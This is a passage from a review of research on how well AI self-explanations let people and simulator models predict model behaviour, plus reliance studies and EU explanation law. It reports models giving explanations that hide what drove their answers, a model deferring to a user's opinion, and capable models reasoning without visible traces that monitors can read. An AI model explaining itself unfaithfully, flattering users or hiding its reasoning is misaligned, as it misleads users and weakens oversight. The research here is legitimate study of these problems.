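where $\alpha$ measures how similar two questions are, and the average covers all pairs of different questions in $C^*$. Precision is the share of inferences that turn out right. If the model answers "yes" for sparrows and owls but "no" for penguins and ostriches, "all birds can fly" has a precision of 50% on those four questions. Generality is higher when the explanation lets the reader predict answers to more varied questions. For instance, "humans do not consume meat" applies to more varied questions than "Muslims do not consume pork".

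Language models wrote the related questions, and crowd workers inferred the model's answers from its explanations. These inferences were hard to standardize. For example, one explanation compared the average lifespans of monkeys and humans, and crowd workers disagreed about whether it let them predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?". Chen and colleagues therefore told them to infer an answer only if the explanation, combined with common sense, implied one.

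On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, or about 80% overall. Precision was similar whether the model wrote its explanation before or after its answer. In one failure, GPT-4 wrote that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but then wrote that it would not be hard to find pork belly there.

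The 80% precision is above the 50% that guessing would give, but Chen and colleagues made no comparison without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed. Precision also leaves out questions that the explanation doesn't help with, which were more than 40% of those the language models wrote for this task. Precision does drop for very bad explanations, falling from 83% to 38% when the researchers made models justify the answer they had not chosen.

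Across explanations of the same answer, precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with people's ratings of plausibility. Different people's ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38, so noisy ratings can't account for the result. This finding suggests that training a model to write explanations people approve of won't necessarily make the model easier to predict.

### Gains for people and for model judges

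In 2026, Hong and Roth added the missing comparison by asking for predictions first without explanations and then with them, using the same collection of yes-or-no questions. The explanations were for answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Two other language models, one weaker than the other, made the predictions. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15.

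The gain for people was much smaller. In a study with 28 volunteers, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The next table shows accuracy in percent for each way the researchers altered the question, with 100 predictions per cell.

| How the question changed | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote a related question | 56 | 54 |
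| GPT-4 wrote a related question | 46 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 wrote a related question | 58 | 58 |
| An assumption changed (a president instead of a king) | 36 | 40 |
| Extra facts added | 76 | 82 |
| A key term replaced ("sports car" for "car") | 76 | 80 |
| A quantity changed ("some birds" for "all birds") | 82 | 84 |

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model's answers, which is a generous reading of their results. Participants made about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, and practice may account for some of that gain. Participants' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. An explanation that makes people much more confident but barely more accurate could easily do harm.

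The judges' larger gains are hard to compare with this. A judge had to decide whether it could infer the model's next answer from the first, so a low score could mean that the judge had often made no prediction. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on questions with extra facts, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Explanations may have helped partly by making it more likely to guess. The language model judge also matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time, so it was a poor substitute for them.

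Judging by their comments, volunteers did well when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned that school lunch programs serve eligible students, and a volunteer correctly predicted that the model would not answer that lunch was guaranteed for everyone. Explanations didn't help when the new question changed a condition the explanation hadn't discussed. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. After reading a comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one volunteer wrongly expected the model to answer that police work is dangerous.

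### Normalized simulatability gain

A gain of five points means more when the simulator could only have gained ten than when it could have gained fifty. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible. If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the simulator's accuracy without and with explanations, the normalized simulatability gain is

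$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise the simulator's accuracy from 70% to 79%, it gains 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is 30%. A rise from 90% to 93% gives the same score. A score of zero means explanations made no difference, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six of their seven datasets were tables of facts about people, such as heart patients or employees, which they turned into short descriptions. A model might read about an employee's age, salary and commute, predict whether she would soon leave her job, and explain why. The seventh dataset contained dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five language models acted as simulators. For each case, a simulator had to predict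 the model's answer to a slightly different one. In the tabular datasets, this was another case from the data that differed in at most two features. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases.

Self-explanations from all 18 models helped on average, raising the simulators' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, an NSG of 11% to 37%. With GPT-5.2's explanations, for instance, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 35%. The smallest models had the least useful explanations, but among the commercial models there was no clear relationship between usefulness and size. NSG can also rank models differently from raw gain. Qwen 3 8B's explanations produced a slightly larger raw gain than Gemini 3 Flash's (8.1 against 7.8 points) but a slightly smaller NSG (29% against 31%).

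In a further test on the Qwen models, Mayne and colleagues compared explanations written for the user with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The explanations helped simulators more, although they averaged 135 words and the chains of thought averaged 722. The longer text may have made the important factors harder to find. Some reasoning may also not appear in writing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), these include problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes.

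### Does a model know something about itself?

Part of the gain in the study by Mayne and colleagues came from correcting the simulators' tendency to expect too many answers to change. When the model's answer had stayed the same, simulators without explanations predicted a change between 17% and 39% of the time, depending on the simulator. With explanations, this fell to between 12% and 20%. Perhaps any sensible argument for the original answer would have had the same effect, whether or not it described the model.

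To find out, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average NSG for the top three models in each family.

| Models being predicted | Own explanations | Other models' explanations | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
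| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations did better in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be due to chance. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's main reason was that she had only recently joined, while Sonnet 4.5 stressed her low salary and junior position given her age and degree. The researchers then changed the case, giving her a higher degree and a few more years at the company. GPT-5.2 switched to predicting that she would stay, while Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five simulators correctly predicted both models' new answers when they had each model's own explanation, but got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

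Mayne and colleagues take the differences as evidence that models have information about how they reach their answers that other models lack. The advantage isn't just due to private reasoning text, because the Gemma models don't produce any. But the same table shows that explanations from other models gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what helped the simulators was available to a model that had only the question and the answer.

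Karvonen and colleagues looked for privileged knowledge in another way and found none. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data to predict how changes to a prompt would affect Qwen3-8B's behavior. Qwen3-8B predicted its own behavior no better than Llama did, and the result was the same with Llama as the target. Both models were small, and the researchers suggest that an advantage might appear with more training data. The two studies also measured different abilities, so they don't directly contradict each other.

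### Explanations that mislead every simulator

Explanations that improve predictions on average can still fail badly in some cases. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, most often with the smallest models. The label is a little too strong, because it doesn't require that any simulator would have predicted correctly without the explanation, and some of these cases may just be hard to predict.

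One of the dilemmas shows how a clear explanation can still lead readers to expect the wrong answer. A self-driving car can continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside it (two doctors, an executive and one other), or swerve and kill four women with the same professions who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Opus 4.5 explained that the numbers and professions were equal, so the car should follow the principle of not actively causing harm. GPT-5.2 gave a similar reason, that the car should not deliberately steer into people outside it. Neither explanation mentioned the victims' sex.

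The researchers then swapped the sexes, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing. The numbers and professions were still equal, and swerving still meant steering into pedestrians. Both models chose to swerve, although anyone applying the stated principle would have predicted that they would again choose to continue.

The principle therefore can't have decided both answers. In each version, the models chose the outcome that killed the men, which would fit an unstated preference for sparing women. One pair of questions can't establish such a preference, particularly since each model answered each version only once. Still, a reader who took either explanation at face value would have wrongly predicted the model's answer to the other version.

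The dilemmas had the lowest average NSG of the seven datasets, 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. Gemma 3 12B scored −30% on the dilemmas, so simulators would have done better to ignore its explanations. In the income dataset as a whole, simulators were more likely to be misled when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues think most failures arise because models struggle to describe how they use the most relevant facts. Some individual cases do look like hidden social bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married manager earned more than $50,000, but changed its answer when she was described as Black and divorced instead, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Both features changed at once, so this case can't show which one mattered.

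Some errors were unavoidable because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The researchers estimated that a simulator that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have had an NSG of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were about 35% for both, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

### Can training make self-explanations more predictive?

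If simulators can score explanations automatically, developers can train models to write explanations that score well. Hase and Potts tried this with models of up to 235 billion parameters in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (February 2026).

The researchers mostly worked with planted cues, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They ran the model on each question with and without the cue. A simulator read the chain of thought from the run with the cue and predicted the model's answer without it. If the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicted correctly. Training then made the rewritten reasoning more likely and the original less likely.

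The training worked well. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a donut that a husband had been saving, and added that they thought it wasn't. Before training, the model reasoned that eating the donut was a minor matter and answered "no". After training, it reasoned that most people would consider this wrong but that it would adjust its answer to the user's opinion, and it still answered "no". The model deferred to the user both times, but only its reasoning after training would let a reader predict how it would have answered if the user had not given an opinion.

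Hase and Potts measured success with a score that combines how often the simulator detects a cue that changed the answer and how often it rules out one that didn't. Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points across four datasets, which they summarize as a 35-point improvement. Training also helped with kinds of cue that the model hadn't seen in training. But for cues that argued against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%.

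The results were much weaker without planted cues. Instead, a language model wrote related questions, for example by asking for the least of something rather than the most. The researchers kept only questions on which the simulator and the task model disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator couldn't succeed by answering for itself. Training raised the simulator's accuracy by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the task model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning text. There was no gain on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge. Training on one kind of question didn't improve results on the other.

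In August, Karvonen and colleagues tested self-explanations on open-ended prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Their software ran a model many times on each prompt, and a second language model looked for unexpected behavior, then edited the prompt in different ways to find the cause. For example, one user asked for an explanation of code with a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 responses. The names "max" and "min" suggested limits, but the code didn't use them that way. With the parameters renamed "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

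In a demanding test of explanations, a simulator is given a conversation and one of these proposed edits, and judges whether the edit would change the behavior. Karvonen and colleagues gave five simulators this task with and without self-explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The models' original explanations didn't help any of the simulators. The researchers then trained both models on tens of thousands of explanations that the software had produced through its experiments. The new explanations helped the weaker simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. They made confident, specific predictions about what would change the behavior, which were often wrong. The strongest simulators could already predict well from the conversation alone, so a wrong explanation was more likely to turn a correct prediction into an incorrect one.

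After training, the models more often named what triggered a behavior when there was a single clear trigger, such as a particular phrase. But the same software had produced both the training data and this test, so Karvonen and colleagues treat the result as preliminary. Training worked better on a narrower task, in which the model only had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a given edit would change its behavior. These answers improved even for kinds of prompt that the models hadn't trained on, and both models came close to the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B. This suggests that models can learn about their own behavior, but it doesn't help a user who doesn't know which edit to ask about.

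### Why the findings differ

Mayne and colleagues found that ordinary self-explanations help, but Karvonen and colleagues found that they don't. Differences between the tasks probably account for much of the disagreement. In Mayne and colleagues' study, a description of a patient or an employee contains between 8 and 13 facts, and the model had to list the ones that mattered most. The next case differed in one or two of those facts, so the explanation had a good chance of covering them. In an open-ended prompt, almost anything could matter, including the order of a list or the name of a parameter, so an explanation may never mention what changes. Karvonen and colleagues also deliberately looked for unexpected behavior, which is likely to have unusual causes. Explanations of ordinary answers to ordinary prompts might be more helpful.

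Karvonen and colleagues also gave simulators three tools for reading a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, and none of them improved predictions either, so the difficulty isn't limited to self-explanations. The contrast between planted cues and freely written questions in Hase and Potts's study fits the same pattern. Training can reward a model for mentioning a planted cue because the cue is a known influence, but nobody knows in advance what the explanation should contain when the question is freely written.

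Researchers also have to choose the counterfactuals, and a poor choice can spoil the test. Mayne and colleagues point out that if the new question is too different from the original, the simulator has to guess what else the model believes, as in the example of pigs and chopsticks. Changing one feature at a time keeps the questions similar, but it can produce impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. Using real cases avoids this problem, but how much they differ from the original still matters. For Qwen 3 32B, the NSG fell steadily as the researchers allowed up to three and then five features to differ. In Hong and Roth's study, people's accuracy depended far more on how the question had changed than on whether they saw an explanation.

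In all of these studies that used more than one simulator, the simulator's strength affected the results. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as a simulator from 65.0% to 76.9%, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79.4% to 84.2%. Normalizing reduces the difference but doesn't remove it, with an NSG of about 34% for Qwen and 23% for Gemini. A stronger simulator can work out more from the case itself, and it may also share the task model's tendencies, which is the same shortcut that undermined the tests of concept-based explanations. Mayne and colleagues did not use the strongest simulators available, so their scores may overstate how much a stronger one would gain.

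A developer checking a powerful model automatically would probably use a strong simulator, and so might gain little from the model's explanations. The implications for human readers are less clear. They know less than a strong language model about many subjects, which leaves them more room to improve, but in Hong and Roth's study they gained far less than either of the judges. That was the only 2026 study described here that tested people, so the only evidence from these studies that self-explanations help a human predict a language model is a two-point gain among 28 volunteers.

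## Should an explanation be judged by what it lets people do?

Most people want an explanation for some purpose beyond predicting the model's outputs. A developer wants to repair the model, a doctor wants to reach the right diagnosis, and a refused applicant wants a loan. Some researchers therefore hold that an explanation is only good or bad for a particular user and purpose, and that a test should measure whether it helps the user achieve that purpose.

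In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving from Mythos to Diagnostics*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) compare explanation methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone and a heart-rate monitor can reveal an irregular rhythm, but neither lets the doctor "understand" a person's health. They think researchers should ask whether a method helps with a well-defined problem, such as finding out whether an image classifier relies on one object to recognize another, and that it is pointless to ask whether the method makes a model understandable in general. They regard a method as only a potential diagnostic until someone has tested it on such a problem.

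### One kind of explanation, three users

An attribution gives every user the same scores, but users need different things from them. Suppose a heatmap of an X-ray gives its highest scores to a watermark in the corner. A developer needs to see many heatmaps to find out whether the classifier regularly relies on watermarks, and she can put up with technical detail. A doctor has only a few minutes for one patient, and this heatmap may be enough reason to disregard the classifier's output, however rare the problem is. If the heatmap highlights the lungs instead, the doctor needs more than the location. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels are active.

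Even an accurate attribution is of little use to a refused loan applicant. It may rank her card balance highest without showing how far she would have to reduce it. To get the loan, she needs to know of a change that she can make and that would reverse the decision. If she wants to contest the decision instead, her best evidence in a discrimination case could be that the bank would have approved her if she were younger, even though she can't change her age. Her purpose therefore affects the foil in a contrastive explanation and also determines which alternatives are worth knowing about.

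Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, surveyed 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 online workers with investing experience about how their priorities would change with the situation. Participants rated 12 criteria from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important) for each of several tasks. The table shows average ratings for seven criteria and three tasks.

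| The explanation... | Learning what a model can do | Deciding with its help | Auditing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| is faithful to the model | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| is open about its own limits | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| conveys how certain the model is | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| is easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| covers everything the model uses | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| helps the user choose what to do next | 3.78 | 3.97 | 3.34 |
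| agrees with what the user already knows | 3.69 | 3.43 | 3.27 |

Completeness varied most among these, ranking third of the 12 criteria for auditing but tenth for decisions. Liao and colleagues conclude that users would give up some faithfulness for ease of understanding when getting to know a model. The ratings support only a small trade-off, since faithfulness never averaged below 4. Agreement with prior knowledge, which is close to plausibility, rated much lower for every task.

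The survey found no significant difference between applications such as lending, hiring and medicine, but with about seven specialists per application it could easily have missed one. It also recorded opinions about imagined situations. People's ratings of particular explanations are a poor guide to how well they work, so people's views on which criteria matter may be unreliable too.

### Does the explanation contain what the task needs?

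If every purpose needs its own test, researchers have to run many experiments. They can't just use prediction tests instead. Liao and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zana Buçinca and others, which found that prediction tests are a poor guide to whether explanations help people with real decisions.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, offer a cheap way to decide which explanations deserve a human test. Their method, called SimEvals, works like this:

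1. The researcher chooses a question that a user would need to answer, such as whether a dataset contains a certain error, and generates many examples with known answers.
2. Each example contains exactly what a human participant would see, including the explanation.
3. A program called an agent learns from some of the examples and then answers the question for new ones.

The agent's accuracy measures whether the explanations contain the information the task requires. If the agent can't learn the task from a thousand examples, people probably can't get the answer from those explanations either. But people may fail even when the agent succeeds, because they may not notice or use information that a program finds easily.

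Chen, Johnson and colleagues compared agents with people on two tasks. In one, the question was whether a model's output would rise if a given feature rose. In the other, it was whether the training data had a particular flaw. To create the flaw, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with the average age, 38, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. They recruited 80 online workers for each task, 20 per type of explanation, who practiced on 15 items and then answered 15 more. The explanations included LIME, SHAP and a generalized additive model (GAM), an inherently interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. Accuracy in percent was:

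| Explanation | Would the output rise? Agent | People | Is the data flawed? Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 48.6 | 67.3 | 40.7 |
| LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 | 100 | 67.4 |
| GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 | 100 | 64.4 |

LIME was the best explanation for the first task, while SHAP and GAM were the best for the second, so a ranking that ignored the task would have misled someone. SHAP's failure on the first task also fits a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that you can't always tell from a SHAP value whether the output rises or falls with a feature.

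The number of explanations mattered as much as the type. When each example contained a single case, the agent detected the flawed data with 63.2% accuracy using SHAP and 57.5% using only the model's outputs. With 1,000 cases, it was always right. The researchers therefore showed people scatter plots of 1,000 cases at once. So an explanation of one prediction may be almost useless to a developer looking for this kind of error, even if it is good for the person the prediction is about.

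The gap between 99.7% and 69.4% shows how far an agent's score can be from human performance, and Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn against using one to estimate the other. Their third comparison is less convincing. They trained agents to predict a model's outputs and found that LIME helped most, as it had for Hase and Bansal's students on tabular data. But the agents, unlike the students, saw an explanation of the output they had to predict, so their perfect accuracy with LIME probably reflects label leakage.

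### Actionability as a standard for the field

Orgad and colleagues want the whole field of interpretability to adopt usefulness as a standard. They call interpretability research, including studies of a model's internal workings, actionable if its findings guide actions whose goal lies outside interpretability. An action only counts if the person would not have taken it otherwise, so testing for it requires the same kind of comparison as measuring a simulation gain. If an applicant pays off her card after reading an explanation but had planned to do so anyway, the payment doesn't count.

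Actionability has two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, from a vague remark that it "could inform safety research" to instructions that someone could carry out. Validation is the strength of the evidence that the action works. A warning that a classifier "may rely on irrelevant words" would score low on both dimensions, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues' repair of the newsgroup classifier would score high because they removed specific words and measured the improvement.

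Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives, not just with each other. For example, some methods steer a language model by changing its internal activity, but on the AxBench benchmark, rewriting the prompt or training the model further often works better. For explanations shown to users, Orgad and colleagues suggest measuring whether people perform the task better and understand the explanation, and whether the explanation stays the same when nothing important has changed. The field does not yet meet this standard. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who judged the work insufficiently actionable.

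They respond to several objections, including that basic research needs no immediate use because nobody knows which ideas will matter. They agree, and say they want actionability only as a yardstick, not as a requirement for every paper. But actionability is a fairer test of an established method than of a new idea, as one of their own examples shows. A 2021 paper described certain layers of a language model as a memory that stores keys and values. It recommended no action, so it would have scored low on both dimensions, but later researchers built on it to edit what models have learned.

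Other critics think safety is the only proper goal, and that work which also makes models more capable could be dangerous. Orgad and colleagues prefer a framework that covers both safety and performance. This preference does not resolve the critics' worry, because an action can be concrete, well tested and still harmful. For example, a lender could use explanations to find out which reasons for refusal provoke the fewest complaints, and the research behind this would count as highly actionable.

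Skeptics also doubt that interpretability methods can beat simpler ones. Orgad and colleagues concede that the evidence is missing for many lines of research, but reply that the field is young and that some methods already work. In one robotics project, tracing which demonstrations harmed training led to state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data. That success is weak evidence about explanations of individual predictions. Orgad and colleagues themselves cite evidence that such explanations do not reliably improve people's performance.

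Participants in the survey by Liao and colleagues ranked actionability eighth of the 12 criteria overall. Liao and colleagues suggest that more specific criteria capture users' goals better, and that actionability is hard to measure without testing the finished application.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

People can rely on a model's advice too much or too little. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in tutoring, defines over-reliance as following an incorrect suggestion into a wrong decision, and under-reliance as ignoring a correct suggestion and deciding wrongly. A useful explanation should reduce at least one of these errors without increasing the other. Ideally, the person and the model together would make better decisions than either alone.

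Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In the first, 27 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the model's answer, and again after seeing either a heatmap or a written explanation from a language model. The explanation left people more confident but no more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the model's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the model's answer and 3.81 after the explanation. Everyone saw the explanation last, so a third look at the puzzle may have contributed to the rise in confidence.

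The second experiment gave 100 people different kinds of help with harder puzzles, chosen so that the model was right on six out of ten. People working alone got 24.6% right. The four groups with the model's help got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no statistically significant differences between them. Even the best group only matched the 60% that anyone could have reached by copying the model's answers.

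Written explanations may have made people too willing to follow the model. Those who saw them chose the model's answer 84.2% of the time when it was right, but found the right answer only 16.2% of the time when it was wrong. People who instead saw the model's probability for each option found the right answer in 37.5% of those cases. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Finding the right answer also isn't a pure measure of avoiding over-reliance, because someone can reject the model's wrong answer and still pick another wrong one.

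A simple rule would have been more accurate than any group, at 69.5%. It accepted the model's answer when the most likely option was clearly ahead of the next, and otherwise used the person's answer. Cohen and colleagues calculated the rule's accuracy afterwards from the answers of people who had seen the probabilities, so the rule still needs testing on new participants. But the result suggests that people used the probabilities less effectively than a fixed rule could.

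The third experiment had a very different result. Eighty people answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with a model that was again right 60% of the time. The table gives the results in percent.

| Help | Agreed when the model was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
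| Answer and probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

The language model's explanations helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and the people who saw them were the only group to beat the model. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best form of help depends on the task. One plausible reason is that readers can check a written argument against a short passage more easily than they can verify a description of shapes in a puzzle.

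Each group had only 20 people. Nobody answered the LSAT questions without help, so the experiment can't show that a person with the model did better than a person alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the puzzles and the newer ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the LSAT, so the task may not be the only reason the results differed. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for recovery on the LSAT, probably because of a copying error, so it is unclear whether the difference in recovery was significant. Even in the best group, people left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

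Earlier research is less encouraging. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. Working together tended to improve on the person's results when the person was better than the AI, but to fall short of the AI's when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

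A 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and others, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, also used LSAT questions, and Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from it. In that study, people and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing a model's weights could likewise make people worse at correcting its mistakes.

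On this evidence, explanations often make people more likely to agree with a model, which helps when the model is right and hurts when it is wrong. An average gain in accuracy can hide the harm, because the average depends on how often the model is right. If a model is right 95% of the time, an explanation that persuaded everyone to agree with it would look like a success, even though nobody would catch the errors in the other 5% of cases.

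### What European law requires

Courts and legislators have also had to decide what an explanation should let people do. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case that began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. However, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, reports that the customer's credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

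The Court's answer, summarized in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), combines two of the criteria that researchers often treat as rivals. The company must faithfully describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", and it must do so in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how, so that they can challenge the decision. Disclosing the algorithm is not enough, because that would not be concise and intelligible. A complete printout of a neural network's parameters would therefore fail the legal test, even though it is perfectly faithful.

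The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. This closely resembles a counterfactual explanation. But the Court only suggested it, and it would not be enough by itself because it leaves out which other data the company used. Räz had raised the same concern about relying on counterfactuals alone.

Companies can object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. They must then give the information to the relevant authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't set a general rule that exempts trade secrets from disclosure.

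Article 86 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right can cover one made by a loan officer who relies on a score. Article 86 is less specific about the data than the Court's ruling, since it doesn't expressly require an account of how each item affected the output.

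Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is uncertain. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The new date for systems used in areas such as employment and access to essential services is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The right to explanation is still in force because the amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in Chapter IX. However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A lender might argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, and an applicant might reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses.

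An analysis from AlgoSoc, a research program on algorithms and society, argues that the right may have limited impact anyway, because it covers only high-risk systems and exists alongside the equivalent right in the GDPR. For now, the Court's interpretation of the GDPR gives a refused applicant the clearer basis for demanding an explanation.

### Can a false explanation do the job?

If explanations are judged by their usefulness, a false one could be good. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but the bank tells her the problem was her card balance. She pays off the card and saves on interest. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights sensible words only when the model is right. Its explanations would also improve users' decisions without being faithful.

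But the applicant's next application may fail, because what she changed hadn't counted against her. She has also lost the chance to challenge a decision based on where she lives. A test that measured only her finances would miss both harms. A false explanation can lead to a good result by luck, but users can't rely on that happening again.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, show how this can go wrong for a developer. They imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor" because of one neuron's activity. If every doctor in the training texts is a man and every man is a doctor, a developer could not tell from those texts whether the neuron responds to the profession or to the person's sex. Responding to the profession would be a bias, while responding to the person's sex could be correct grammar. If she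 wrongly concluded that the neuron responds to the profession, she might disable it to remove the bias and so damage correct translations. To find out which it responds to, she would have to test the model on texts about women who are doctors or men who are not.

Lee and colleagues describe a feature that seemed to control a language model's refusals in chat conversations, but the finding did not hold for ordinary web text. They argue that an interpretation can reliably guide repairs only if it makes claims that tests could disprove, holds up when others repeat the work or the data changes, and predicts failures that nobody has seen yet.

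How faithful an explanation must be depends on what the person using it wants to do. The applicant needs only a true account of how changes to her data would affect the decision, but that isn't enough for a developer who edits the model's internal parts. An auditor needs the explanation to be both accurate and complete, because any feature it omits could be the one that is illegal to use.

Faithfulness hardly matters for some uses. A reader of an LSAT explanation can check the argument against the passage, and a valid argument supports the answer even if the language model reached it in some other way. The explanation is then evidence about the question, not about the model. This only works when the user can check the reasons independently, which the refused applicant can't do because her question is about the model itself.
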